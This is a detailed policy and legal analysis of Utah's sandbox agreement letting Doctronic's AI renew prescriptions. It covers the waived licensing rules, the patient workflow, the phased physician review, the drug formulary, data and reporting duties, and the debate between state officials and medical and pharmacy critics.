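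Schedule A suspends enforcement of rule R156-1-602 without requiring the AI to follow it, because Section 16(A) does not mention the rule. Doctronic's proposal restores much of the rule's content, including identity checks, patient consent and a free choice of pharmacy, but not the patient's ability to correct health information or obtain a record on request.

### What stays in force

All law that the agreement does not expressly waive or modify still applies to Doctronic, including laws that change during the pilot. Separate clauses restate this for privacy, data protection, cybersecurity and disclosure laws, and cover common law as well as statutes. Doctronic must also obtain any other permits it needs.

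The agreement waives no disclosure regulation, but the Division also promises not to enforce the telehealth rule, R156-1-602. That rule is partly a disclosure regulation, because it requires providers to tell patients certain things before a first encounter. The two clauses are consistent only if the duty to disclose still applies and the Division does not enforce it.

Section 15(E) excludes Doctronic's other services, so the chatbot and video visits remain under the same rules as before. Section 5(B) bars the company from using its relief to offer anything outside the proposal. If a patient asked about a new rash during a renewal and the AI prescribed a cream, the ordinary licensing laws would apply to that prescription.

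### Prosecutors and other regulators

The agreement's promises bind only the Division. Unlawful practice is a crime as well as a licensing offence, so a county prosecutor or the attorney general could in principle still charge Doctronic or a named prescriber.

The licensing law treats criminal prosecution and administrative enforcement as separate. Under the physicians' penalties section of the Utah Code, if a court convicts a licensee of unlawful conduct before the Division brings its own case, the Division may not also fine the licensee for the same conduct. This implies that a prosecutor need not wait for the Division to act. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also accepts that a company that breaks the law or breaches its agreement is subject to all applicable criminal penalties.

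A prosecution would still be difficult. A valid permission would be a defence. Even if the permission were invalid, the defendant could produce a contract signed by the state's chief licensing official, and courts are reluctant to convict people who relied on official permission. Prosecutors would probably also want the Division's investigators and expertise. The risk is small, but a physician deciding whether to lend their name to the service may reasonably consider it.

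Other regulators can still act. The telehealth statute gives the state's health department its own enforcement power over the facilities and programmes it licenses. Medical boards in other states have not promised to refrain from acting, which could matter to a named prescriber licensed in several of those states.

### Pharmacists

It is unclear whether the agreement protects pharmacists. Section 15(A) cites the pharmacy statute only to describe the pharmacist's licence. None of the promises mentions pharmacists, and the list of rules the Division will not enforce includes nothing from the pharmacy statute. Pharmacists also could not claim they didn't know a renewal was AI-generated, because Doctronic must identify every such renewal.

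A pharmacist would still have good defences to a complaint. Permission to authorise a renewal "to a pharmacist" would be pointless if the pharmacist could not fill it. Section 15(B) does not limit its protection to Doctronic, so it might extend to others involved in a covered renewal, although dispensing a drug is quite different from using an AI to authorise it. The order carries a practitioner's name, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy maintains that a licensed practitioner still issues it. The Division also regulates pharmacists and could hardly punish them for carrying out an agreement it signed.

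Discipline is therefore very unlikely, but the drafters could have ruled it out in a sentence. Utah's legislature ruled it out for a similar problem in 2009, when it allowed clinicians to prescribe antibiotics for the sexual partner of a patient with gonorrhoea or chlamydia without first establishing a relationship with the partner. The Utah Code says that neither the clinician who prescribes the drug nor the pharmacist who dispenses it is engaging in unlawful or unprofessional conduct, and it names the relevant sections of the pharmacy statute.

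### When the protection ends

Either the Office or Doctronic can terminate the agreement, and Doctronic loses its protection on receipt of the notice. The Division cannot terminate it, even though it made the promises that protect Doctronic. If the Division lost confidence in the AI, it would have to persuade the Office to act.

The effect of a breach is less clear. Under section 15(B), the promise lasts "so long as" Doctronic abides by the agreement, which suggests that even a late monthly report could end it at once. Section 6(J) sets out a slower process for failures to meet the company's obligations, in which the Office may ask for more information and a plan to fix the problem. If Doctronic cannot produce an adequate plan, the agreement becomes void and the Division may then use its normal powers. The parties probably intended the slower process to apply, since they would have had little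 reason to include it if every lapse ended the promise automatically.

The agreement also does not settle whether the Division could act later against renewals that the AI authorised during the pilot. Section 15(B) applies "during the period specified in section 2". This could mean that the Division will never punish conduct from that period, or only that it will bring no cases until the period is over. The difference matters in practice because the 2023 penalties section gives the Division a year from the date of a report to issue a citation. The first reading is much better, because under the second Doctronic could be fined for everything it had done as soon as the agreement expired, which would make the promise nearly worthless.

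### The rules compared

| Rule | Normal effect | Effect under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **General prescribing law** | Only a licensed practitioner may authorise a renewal | Doctronic may do so with its AI, for Utah residents and drugs on the formulary |
| **58-1-501(1), unlawful conduct** | Forbids unlicensed practice, prescribing without authority and helping others to do so | The Division does not enforce it for covered renewals or against the named prescriber |
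| **R156-1-501(2)(b)** | Forbids practising through a business that the Division has not properly licensed | Same |
| **58-1-501(2) and the professions' own conduct sections** | Allow the Division to discipline clinicians for unprofessional conduct | The Division does not enforce them against a named prescriber who has no contact with patients or other providers |
| **26B-4-704(2)(a), (d) and (g)** | Require ordinary standards of practice, follow-up care and a report to the regular provider | The AI must comply, though it has no licence whose scope it could observe |
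| **26B-4-704(2)(b) and (c)** | Require a provider-patient relationship, a history, a diagnosis and a check for contraindications | Treated as met if the AI follows the patient workflow |
| **26B-4-704(2)(e)** | Requires familiarity with medical and emergency services near the patient | Treated as met if the AI follows the escalation protocols |
| **26B-4-704(2)(f)** | Requires medical records that patients can obtain | Does not apply to the AI |
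| **26B-4-704(4)** | Forbids prescribing solely from a questionnaire, an email or the patient's own history | Treated as met if the AI follows the patient workflow |
| **26B-4-704(5)** | Forbids telehealth without an active licence in good standing | Does not apply to the AI |
| **R156-1-602** | Sets detailed telehealth procedures on identity, consent, follow-up and access to records | The Division does not enforce it while the AI meets its remaining telehealth duties |
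| **Pharmacy statute, 58-17b** | Requires a lawful order before a pharmacist dispenses | No express change and no express protection for pharmacists |
| **Criminal penalties for unlawful conduct** | Allow prosecution for a class A misdemeanour | No promise from prosecutors, though a valid permission would be a defence |
| **Privacy, cybersecurity and disclosure law** | Protects patients' data and requires companies to inform them | Remains in force, except that the Division does not enforce the disclosure duties in R156-1-602 |

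## The conditions Doctronic accepted

In return for the relief in Schedule A, Doctronic agreed to run the service as described in its own proposal, which became Schedule B. The company wrote the proposal to win the state over, and parts of it read like a sales pitch (Doctronic calls its product "the world's best artificial intelligence health assistant"), but the agreement makes its methods and safety protocols binding. The precise ones give patients real protection, though the Office has little to enforce where the wording is vague.

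Section 6 adds duties on disclosure, data, reporting and publicity. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can prescribe further safeguards and can relax any duty in section 6 in writing, according to the signed text it posted.

### One renewal from start to finish

Suppose Ana, a 61-year-old in Vernal, takes 20 mg of lisinopril once a day for high blood pressure. She has no refills left and asks Doctronic for a renewal.

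Before the AI discusses her request, Doctronic must give Ana its name and contact details and tell her that she is dealing with generative AI. It must also explain exactly how it will use and share her information, and how she can complain to the Office. The request ends unless Ana acknowledges all this and consents to taking part. The agreement does not require Doctronic to tell her whether a physician will check the renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, though many patients would care about that more than any of the required disclosures.

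Ana then opens a free account and proves her identity through an outside company that meets a federal standard for remote identity checks. The proposal names CLEAR and ID.me as the likely candidates. Because each account is tied to a verified person, nobody can get extra renewals by opening several accounts.

The live service apparently also checks that the patient is physically in Utah. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, reports this step, but Schedule B doesn't include it, and the state's permission depends on where the patient lives. If Ana asked for her renewal while visiting Nevada, she would qualify under the agreement, but the service would probably turn her down.

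Next, Ana photographs her pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the drug, dose and prescribing details, and compares the name on the label with her verified identity. If it cannot identify her, match the name or read the prescription, Doctronic tells her that it cannot help and gives her an email address for technical support. It connects her with a physician only if she asks for one.

Doctronic then queries the Surescripts network for a more recent prescription. If Ana's doctor raised the dose to 40 mg last month, the AI must hand the case to a provider with a Utah licence. The proposal does not cover a search that finds nothing, perhaps because her pharmacy's records are missing from the network. The general rule on conflicting information might apply, but it would have been better to specify what happens in this case, since the search is the main check on what Ana says and photographs.

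If the records agree, the AI interviews the patient. The proposal lists eight things the AI must establish but not which answers should stop a renewal, so the right-hand column below gives ordinary medical examples of such answers for lisinopril.

| What the AI must establish | An answer from Ana that should cause concern |
|---|---|
| **Medication:** exact name, dose, frequency and route | She takes two tablets a day, though the label says one |
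| **Indication:** the condition it treats | She does not know why she takes it |
| **Efficacy:** whether it is working | Her blood pressure at home is still about 170/100 |
| **Safety:** new side effects or changes in her response | Her lips or tongue have swollen, a rare but dangerous reaction to this type of drug |
| **Interactions:** her other medicines and supplements | She has started spironolactone, which together with lisinopril can raise potassium to a harmful level |
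| **Clinical status:** new illnesses, medical events and laboratory tests | She has not had a kidney or potassium test for years |
| **Allergies:** current allergies and new sensitivities | She once reacted badly to enalapril, a closely related drug |
| **Symptoms:** those linked to the drug or the condition | She feels faint when she stands up |

This list is sensible and more thorough than the review many patients get when a busy clinic renews a prescription. Doctronic says the live service also uses First Databank, a commercial drug database, to check for drug interactions.

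### Approval, escalation and the pharmacist

If Ana's answers raise no concerns and fit the clinical guidelines, the AI approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days and sends the renewal to the pharmacy she chose. In Phase One, a Utah-licensed physician reviews the renewal first.

Otherwise the AI must escalate. The proposal lists three automatic triggers: clinical complexity above "predetermined safety thresholds", conflicting information, and signs that the drug may be causing complications. It does not disclose the thresholds. Utah's later agreement with Legion Health, which covers psychiatric drugs, has more specific triggers. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists them as suicidality, severe adverse effects, signs of mania, pregnancy and a patient's request for human review. Pregnancy would have been useful on Doctronic's list too, because lisinopril can seriously harm a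 fetus. The AI might learn of a pregnancy when it asks about recent changes in health, but the eight checks don't require it to ask about pregnancy specifically.

Under the proposal, the AI either approves a renewal request or passes it to a physician. The proposal does not describe the AI refusing a request on clinical grounds. This is the safer design, because a patient with swollen lips needs medical help and not just a rejection. But the reporting clause requires Doctronic to count "denied" requests, so the parties may have thought of escalations as denials.

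Ana can also ask for a physician at any point. The proposal promises immediate attention for urgent cases but sets no response time for the rest. It also doesn't promise that the physician's help will be free, though Doctronic must pay for the account and the identity and prescription checks. However, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's FAQ now tells patients in any active pilot that they can request a free telehealth consultation at any hour. The agreement does not set a price for the renewal itself. Dinsmore reported a price of $4, while Doctronic's website describes the service as currently free.

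The renewal reaches the pharmacy labelled as the AI's work. Doctronic must give the pharmacist a direct way to refer it to a Doctronic physician licensed in Utah. According to the Office, the service can also give the pharmacist the original prescriber's details on request. This could be more useful, since Ana's own doctor knows her and the Doctronic physician probably does not. The pharmacist may also know something the AI missed, such as a new drug Ana collected the day before.

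After a limited number of AI renewals of the same drug, Ana must see a clinician with a Utah licence, in person or by telehealth. The proposal leaves the number to "the accepted standard of care" for each drug, so it is unclear from the agreement how long she could take lisinopril before anyone examined her.

### The three phases as signed

The amount of physician review depends on how many patients the service has already handled.

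| | Patients | Physician review | What Doctronic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Phase One** | First 250 | Every decision, before the renewal goes to the pharmacy | How often the AI approves requests, how often physicians agree with it, and how often prescriptions reach the pharmacy's system |
| **Phase Two** | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
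| **Phase Three** | All later patients | 5 to 10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and an annual review of the whole system | The same, plus patient satisfaction and the time from request to pharmacy |

In the first two phases, the reviewing physicians assess the AI's interview as well as its result. They consider whether the AI took an accurate history, screened properly for interactions and reasoned well about symptoms. This is a good feature because an AI that interviews poorly can still reach the right answer for one patient and then the wrong one for the next.

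A physician reviews the 200th patient's case before the patient gets any tablets, but the 251st patient may start taking them before anyone has reviewed the case. The signed text sets no deadline for this later review and does not specify what should happen if the reviewer would have refused the renewal. In its April 2026 letter to the Medical Licensing Board, the Utah Department of Commerce described the Phase Two review as coming "soon after the prescription is issued". A fixed number of days would have been easy to add, and without one a patient could finish a 30-day supply before the review.

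In Phase Three, at least 90% of renewals could go out without physician review. Doctronic's software would still monitor them. Under the proposal, a language model would grade every conversation, and alerts would flag medication errors, dangerous interactions and signs that a patient is getting worse. These checks should catch some mistakes, but they are a weaker safeguard than an outside reviewer because the company runs both the AI and its monitor.

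Doctronic plans to use clinical outcomes to train the AI further and to update its guidelines and safety settings, but the patient counts do not restart after an update. Physicians could therefore review 250 patients' renewals under one version and stop reviewing in advance just as a different version came into use. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

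### Benchmarks without a pass mark

Doctronic calls its measures benchmarks, but the signed agreement sets no scores that the company must reach. On a literal reading, the pilot enters Phase Two after the 250th patient, no matter how often the physicians have disagreed with the AI. For some of the measures, it is not obvious whether a higher score is better. A high approval rate, for example, might mean that the AI suits most patients or that it approves too readily.

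Legion's agreement shows that the state could have asked more of Doctronic. A physician must agree with Legion's AI in over 98% of the first 250 requests and over 99% of the next 1,000, which allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. Fierce Healthcare reports that, in Doctronic's early results, physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew, which would not have met the 98% threshold.

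The Department of Commerce told the board that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before moving to Phase Two, and that each disagreement is analysed and its risk scored using an established academic method. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that the move "still requires this office's approval". The signed text contains no such approval step, but the Office can prescribe one as a safeguard or threaten to end the agreement, so it can keep Doctronic in Phase One for as long as it likes. Neither the company nor the public can tell from the contract how good the results have to be.

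### Whether the count runs by patient or by drug class

Other accounts describe a stricter Phase One than the signed agreement does. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (January 14, 2026) says that physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, and Dinsmore gives a similar account.

A change to the contract accounts for most of the difference. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the pilot was originally going to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each "medication group" advances separately after 250 prescriptions within that group. This summary is slightly inaccurate because the original contract counted patients rather than prescriptions, and one patient may renew three drugs.

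The Office does not date the change and does not appear to have published the amendment. A short written approval from the Office's director would be enough to make the change. The timing is odd because the law firms were already describing the stricter rule in early 2026, but the Office lists the change together with the removal of a drug that, in May, it was still only proposing to remove. Perhaps Doctronic had promised from the start to count by class, and the Office later made the promise binding. Or the parties may have changed the rule before launch, and the Office was slow to mention it.

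The new rule requires far more review. The Office does not define a medication group, but if each of the nine drug classes in Schedule C counts as one, 2,250 prescriptions would need review before the last class left Phase One. Using the 14 categories on Doctronic's public list, the total would be 3,500. Less common types of drug would also be reviewed separately. Under the original rule, blood thinners could have moved to Phase Two on the basis of 250 patients taking blood-pressure pills and statins.

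Counting prescriptions by drug class can still leave some drugs almost untested. Ana's lisinopril is in the cardiovascular class, which will probably be one of the first to reach 250 prescriptions. Lisinopril and a few other very common drugs could account for nearly all of those, leaving hardly any for a drug like hydralazine.

The sources also disagree about how many renewals physicians will review in Phase Two, and the Office's description of the change does not explain why. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will check a 10% sample in Phase Two, and Dinsmore says sampling of roughly 10% begins as soon as the first 250 renewals are complete. The signed text requires a physician to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, and the state's April letter also describes clinician review after renewals are issued, without mentioning a sample. These accounts most likely merged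 Phase Two with Phase Three. If Doctronic does intend to sample in Phase Two, it needs the Office's written approval, and physicians would review the renewals of about 100 patients instead of 1,000.

### The drugs on the formulary

Schedule C has 192 entries. Officials and the press usually say 190 or 191, and Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* gives a total of 190 above a table of 191. The table lacks only one Schedule C entry, the lidocaine patch.

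| Class in Schedule C | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Inflammation and pain** | 50 | albuterol, ibuprofen, prednisone |
| **Cardiovascular** | 42 | lisinopril, atorvastatin, furosemide |
| **Digestion and nutrition** | 32 | omeprazole, vitamin B12 |
| **Mental and brain health** | 21 | sertraline, donepezil |
| **Women's health** | 15 | contraceptives, estradiol |
| **Metabolic** | 12 | metformin, levothyroxine |
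| **Eyes** | 8 | latanoprost |
| **Men's health** | 7 | tamsulosin, sildenafil |
| **Blood thinners** | 5 | apixaban, clopidogrel |

The total slightly exaggerates the pilot's scope, since people can buy many of these products without a prescription, including vitamin C, melatonin and loratadine. Some of the drugs also don't fit the list's description as maintenance medicines, such as a cough and cold mixture and ketorolac, a strong painkiller whose tablets patients should take for no more than five days. The formulary does not prevent a 30-day renewal of ketorolac, though the AI's guidelines should.

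Doctronic says its clinical team drew up the list and independent pharmacists reviewed it. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, several physicians or pharmacists licensed in Utah then recommended removing more drugs, and the parties did so before the service began. The signed and public lists differ by only one entry, so most of those removals must have happened before the parties signed.

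The signed agreement expressly excludes only controlled substances. The Office and Doctronic say that injectables and short-course antibiotics are also excluded, and the Office adds drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Doctronic's co-chief executive, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that the company excluded all injectables for safety and hopes to add some diabetes and weight-loss drugs later.

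Schedule C does not enforce these exclusions well, because it names ingredients without giving their strength or form. It lists medroxyprogesterone as a contraceptive, and Doctronic's public list includes Depo-Provera, an injection, among the drug's brands. The exclusion for laboratory monitoring cannot be meant literally, because patients on levothyroxine need thyroid tests and Ana needs kidney and potassium tests. The Office presumably means drugs that need unusually close monitoring, such as warfarin and lithium, neither of which is on the list.

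The second entry, a headache medicine that combines acetaminophen, caffeine and butalbital, was the most awkward. Butalbital is a barbiturate, a type of sedative that can cause dependence, and the proposal excludes all controlled substances. Federal law controls butalbital itself, but the Drug Enforcement Administration has long exempted certain combinations with acetaminophen. In 2022 it proposed to end that exemption. If the exemption still covered this product in October 2025, and Utah had no stricter rule, the entry did not break the proposal's ban. It was still a bad choice for a list that was supposed to focus on drugs with "low abuse potential".

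The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since removed butalbital and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide, without giving its reasons in the notice of the change. It may have removed them one at a time, since the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Medical Licensing Board, mentions only one removal and does not name the drug. Doctronic's public list includes both drugs, so it is probably out of date.

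### Data, reports and publicity

The agreement's limits on patient data are among its strictest terms. Doctronic may not sell users' information or use it for advertising "or other commercial purposes", even after removing everything that identifies the patient. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, generally allows companies to sell data once they have properly de-identified it. Doctronic must also meet the state's own data policies as if it were a government body. It must encrypt patient data, restrict and log access, and keep only what it needs for continuing care and quality checks.

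The agreement is less clear about whether Doctronic may use the data to improve its other products. The proposal expressly includes training on clinical outcomes to improve the renewal system, so the agreement must allow that use. Training the company's general chatbot on Ana's interview looks like a commercial purpose, and the safer reading is that the agreement forbids it.

Every month, Doctronic must send the Office a report that includes:

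- how many requests the AI accepted and how many it denied
- how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed
- trends that the company's physicians have noticed
- information about user complaints
- excerpts from a random sample of successful and unsuccessful cases, without patients' identities

Separate agreement rates for acceptances and denials are useful because a wrong acceptance may give someone a harmful drug, while a wrong denial may leave them without a drug they need. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has already used its freedom to adjust these duties. It says that it and Doctronic agreed to begin with core safety data and add economic and public health outcomes later.

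Doctronic must also report its benchmark results and any complaint or adverse health outcome it learns of. It does not have to follow up with patients, so it may never hear of some injuries, and it has no deadline for reporting those it does hear of. The missing deadline hardly mattered while state law required immediate reporting of consumer harm, but H.B. 320 repealed that duty and nothing in the signed agreement replaces it. The Office describes a 24-hour deadline for severe adverse events in its newer pilots, in which AI diagnoses and treats a few conditions, and the same deadline would suit Doctronic.

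Doctronic also promised in its proposal to share the benchmark results with the state medical board. The board is not a party to the agreement and could not easily enforce that promise. Doctronic must submit a final report on any harm, lawsuits and complaints within 30 days of the agreement's end.

Doctronic may not mention the agreement in advertising, media or promotional material without the Office's written approval. Its website describes the formulary as "approved by the state of Utah" and the programme as operating under state authorisation. The Office may well have approved this wording, since it has also publicised the pilot. But a patient could easily take the wording to mean that the state endorses Doctronic, although the agreement states that it is not an endorsement.

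### What happens if Doctronic breaks the terms

The contract's only real sanction is the loss of Doctronic's protection. It sets no fines or damages for a late report or a misused record. Doctronic can avoid that loss with a plan to fix the problem, but the Office alone decides whether the plan is adequate. The 2024 Act was harsher. According to FindLaw's copy, a company that violated the law or its agreement could be removed immediately and face any applicable civil and criminal penalties.

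Ending the pilot over a minor breach would be excessive, so the Office needs a milder response. It could probably use its power to prescribe safeguards to order Doctronic to return to physician review of every renewal. The Office says that a severe adverse event triggers that return immediately in the newer diagnosis and treatment pilots. Doctronic's signed agreement leaves the decision to the Office.

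The agreement also makes no provision for patients if the service stops. Because the protection ends as soon as notice is given, Doctronic would have no time to finish pending requests or warn people who rely on the service. If Ana had a week of lisinopril left, she would have to find a doctor, pay for a video visit or ask her pharmacist for an emergency refill.

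## The case for the agreement and the case against it

Supporters of the agreement mostly point to what happens to patients who cannot get a renewal in time, while opponents point to what a clinician might notice when deciding whether to grant one. Many opponents would let an AI question the patient and draft the renewal, so the dispute is mainly about the later phases, when a renewal can reach the pharmacy before any physician has approved it.

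### Access and routine work

About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, according to figures cited in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's May 2026 memorandum, and new patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment. People without a provider may have to find a doctor before they can replace an expired prescription. The Office argues that the AI could cut the wait to minutes, and expects it to especially help people who live far from a clinic or are between doctors. State officials also say AI will save patients money, as Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports.

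Leana Wen, an emergency physician at George Washington University, similarly writes in a column quoted by Deseret News (2026) that patients struggle to reach the right person at a doctor's office, or the office insists on a visit. Some put the visit off and go without their medicine, which can be dangerous for people with high blood pressure, diabetes or heart disease. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a JAMA Health Forum article republished by Stanford Law School, also points to provider shortages and cost, and calls the pilot "a measured step".

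Supporters add that most of this work is routine. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) argues that most renewals carry little risk because the patient already has experience with the drug. This is reasonable, since many side effects appear soon after a patient starts a drug, and Doctronic's AI is not allowed to start anyone on a new drug. If software handled the simple cases, physicians would have more time for the difficult ones. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Perrone that he envisions doctors managing thousands more patients than they can today.

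The state may have overstated how common renewals are. In its January announcement, the Utah Department of Commerce wrote, without giving a source, that renewals make up roughly 80% of all medication activity. The figure probably includes ordinary refills, which need no new decision.

### Testing before legislating

The state's other main argument is that a pilot produces evidence on whether to change a rule and what the new one should say. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its answers to common questions that most of Utah's rules are older than this technology, so a rule can block a useful product for reasons unrelated to the harm it was meant to prevent. Margaret Busse, who heads the Department of Commerce, told Nolan (2026), in *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn*, that she hoped to learn where AI can responsibly handle low-risk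 medical interactions and bring down costs.

This argument looks stronger when Utah's agreement is compared with what other states are considering. Perrone reports that lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to formally license AI medical services, many of them based on a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI. Utah's agreement covers one company for 12 months, and the Office can end it at any time. If a legislature is going to decide whether to license these services anyway, it would do better to have data first.

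So far, however, the test has produced little evidence of benefit. In an update on roughly the first three months of the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. It had heard anecdotally that patients liked the service's many languages, constant availability and immediate answers, and that some pharmacists found it convenient. Putting safety first was sensible, but the case for the pilot therefore still rests on general claims about missed medication.

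Senator Kirk Cullimore, who sponsored the 2024 AI law, said in the January announcement that the partnership reinforced the principle of "doctor, not device". This describes Phase One well, since a physician approves every renewal, but it describes Phase Three poorly because physicians review only a sample.

Utah's wider experiment now includes several companies. Two of the state's medical institutions, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*. Their participation makes it harder to present the dispute as one between the state and the medical profession, though a health system can join the experiment without approving of Doctronic's last phase.

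### The figures on missed medication

Supporters often say that failure to take medicines as prescribed, known as non-adherence, causes 125,000 deaths a year in the US and costs $100 billion or more. The Office's memorandum gives a range of $100 billion to $300 billion and cites a 2014 article by Iuga and McGuire for both numbers. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare the figures were 125,000 preventable deaths and $100 billion.

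The number of deaths attributed to non-adherence has no known origin. Katrina Firlik, a neurosurgeon who co-founded a company to improve adherence, tried to trace it for a presentation to investors in 2009. In *The unstoppable momentum of a medical “fact” with no source*, Firlik (2022) recounts that each paper cited another until she reached a federal report on causes of death. The report did not mention non-adherence, because such reports are compiled from death certificates, on which non-adherence is not an allowable cause.

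The Office's 2014 citation cannot be the origin either, since the number was already circulating when Firlik looked for it. Physician's Weekly attributes it to a review article, which probably repeats it from an earlier source. Firlik used the figure in her presentation anyway, partly because her competitors did. She has since stopped using it, although she suspects the true number is higher.

The cost estimate is easier to trace, but it is old. Pharmacy Times' *What is the true cost of medication nonadherence* attributes the range of $100 billion to $289 billion to a review that collected earlier estimates, the most recent from 2009.

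*Health and Economic Burden of Poor Medication Adherence in the United States*, an analysis from the health economics society ISPOR, gives an estimate with a clearer basis. It attributes 37,000 deaths a year from coronary heart disease to poor adherence to drugs for blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. The estimate covers only one cause of death, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the larger number.

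The same analysis suggests that better adherence is well worth paying for but raises health spending, whereas Utah promised in its announcement to reduce it. In 2003 dollars, the analysis found that poor adherence added $51.9 billion a year to medical costs but avoided $155.8 billion in drug spending. The net loss of $138.5 billion arises because the analysis also values the health that patients lose at $242.3 billion. The effect on spending may be more favorable today because many of the drugs on Doctronic's formulary are now cheap generics.

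### How much a faster renewal could fix

A faster renewal helps only people who want the drug, can afford it and have no valid prescription. Much non-adherence has other causes. US patients never fill about one in five new prescriptions, and they take about half of the rest incorrectly, according to *CDC Grand Rounds* (Neiman, Ruppar and colleagues, 2017). Doctronic's AI cannot help with unfilled new prescriptions, because it cannot issue a first prescription. It can reduce incorrect use only a little, because an expired prescription explains some interruptions but not wrong doses or forgotten tablets.

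The reasons patients give for not following their prescriptions support the same conclusion. *The Benefits and Risks of Adherence to Medical Therapy*, a research review by Scialli, Saavedra and Fugh-Berman, lists cost, side effects, forgetting, and doubts about whether the drug is necessary or works. In one survey of people aged 55 or older, almost 17% of American respondents said cost had kept them from taking medicines as prescribed.

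Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from friction in getting a prescription, and that Doctronic could solve at least one part of it. That 30% includes people who can't afford their medicine, and a quicker renewal doesn't help them. Even if expired prescriptions caused the full 30%, they would account for 37,500 of the 125,000 deaths a year nationally, and about 375 of those would be in Utah, which has about 1% of the country's population. The pilot could prevent only a fraction of Utah's share, because many patients take drugs that are not on the formulary, will never use the service or would get a renewal in time without it. The size of that fraction is unknown, because neither Pavelle nor the Office's memorandum separates out expired prescriptions.

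It is also unclear how many of the deaths the missed drugs caused. In the Coronary Drug Project, a heart disease trial, patients who reliably took their placebo survived more often than those who did not. Scialli and colleagues call this the healthy adherer effect. People who take their pills regularly may also eat better, drink less and wear seat belts, so a simple comparison of the two groups exaggerates what the pills do.

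A lapse can still harm a person who has run out of a blood thinner. The argument from access is a good one for patients like that, but the national totals don't show how many there are.

### Renewal as a medical decision

The most prominent objection came from the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) in a letter dated April 20. Eleven of the board's 14 members at the time signed it, including eight physicians and three physician assistants. They supported the legislature's wish to explore AI but asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, pending further discussion. They also complained that the state had not consulted them before the launch.

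They mainly argue that every refill "requires reassessment and clinical decision-making". Someone has to consider whether the dose is still right and the drug still works, and check for side effects, new interactions and new reasons not to take it. Otherwise, they warn, patients could stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, told Perrone that a drug that was once appropriate for a patient may no longer be appropriate. Smith, who was speaking only for himself, gave the example of blood thinners, which are on Doctronic's formulary and become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. He often finds that a patient's medical history or situation has changed after six months.

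The letter's central claim is too strong if taken literally, because nobody has to reassess the patient before each refill. When the board wrote, a Utah prescriber could authorise a year of refills at once, and the limit is now two years for prescriptions written since May 6, 2026. But these long intervals strengthen the board's argument about renewals. The renewal may be the only point at which someone has to reconsider the drug, and an AI that approved too readily would remove that check. Supporters can reply that busy clinics already approve many renewals with little thought. That is a good reason not to compare the AI with an ideal physician, but it is also a reason to improve the clinics.

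The Office has accepted part of the objection. In its May memorandum, it proposed that the AI screen patients for signs of bleeding before each renewal of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, and pass the case to a physician if any answer is positive. Patients on these drugs would get 30 days' supply at first, see a physician at about 90 days, and have a physician review their case twice a year after that. The Office proposed similar limits on long-term prednisone and on chlorthalidone, a diuretic. These precautions are sensible, but they are hard to reconcile with describing all the renewals as routine.

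The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' organisation, largely agrees with the board. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Nolan that patients are at risk whenever someone makes a clinical decision without appropriate physician oversight, and that even routine care requires "the ability to recognize when something isn't routine at all". He also argued that a small error rate can do real harm at scale. A 1% error rate would affect 10 patients in a thousand and 1,000 in a hundred thousand. Physicians with the same error rate would affect as many patients, but their mistakes vary from one physician to another, while a flaw in one AI could affect every patient in similar circumstances until someone found it.

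Supporters and opponents of the agreement have questioned each other's motives. Adam Meier, the Cicero Institute's director for health policy, told Perrone that doctors' resistance comes mainly from economic interests and concern about jobs. The board alleged in its letter that "AI or other financial motivations" had overridden patient safety. In its reply, the Utah Department of Commerce denied any interest in a company's financial success. Physicians have an income to protect and Doctronic has a product to sell, so it is reasonable to scrutinise what each of them says, but examining their motives doesn't show whether a patient with an undiagnosed ulcer will get more apixaban.

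### What pharmacists say

In Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026), the pharmacist Mohamed Jalloh, giving his personal view, opposed letting an AI authorise renewals, especially for mental health. He said that a patient's psychiatric drugs may need adjusting after a sudden life event, and that an AI is unlikely to handle that well. The formulary includes common antidepressants such as sertraline.

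David Nau, a professor of pharmacy at Ohio Northern University, was less opposed in principle but doubted that the service would reach many of the people it is for. He expects that most patients will learn they have no refills left only when the pharmacy tells them, and the pharmacy may then contact their usual doctor as before. Patients without internet access or much confidence with technology may not be able to use the service. Pharmacists could send people to Doctronic, but it would still work best for those who already manage their medicines carefully.

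Nau also worried that a patient's usual doctor would not find out about a renewal. The agreement still requires renewals to be reported to that doctor, though the report could go unread.

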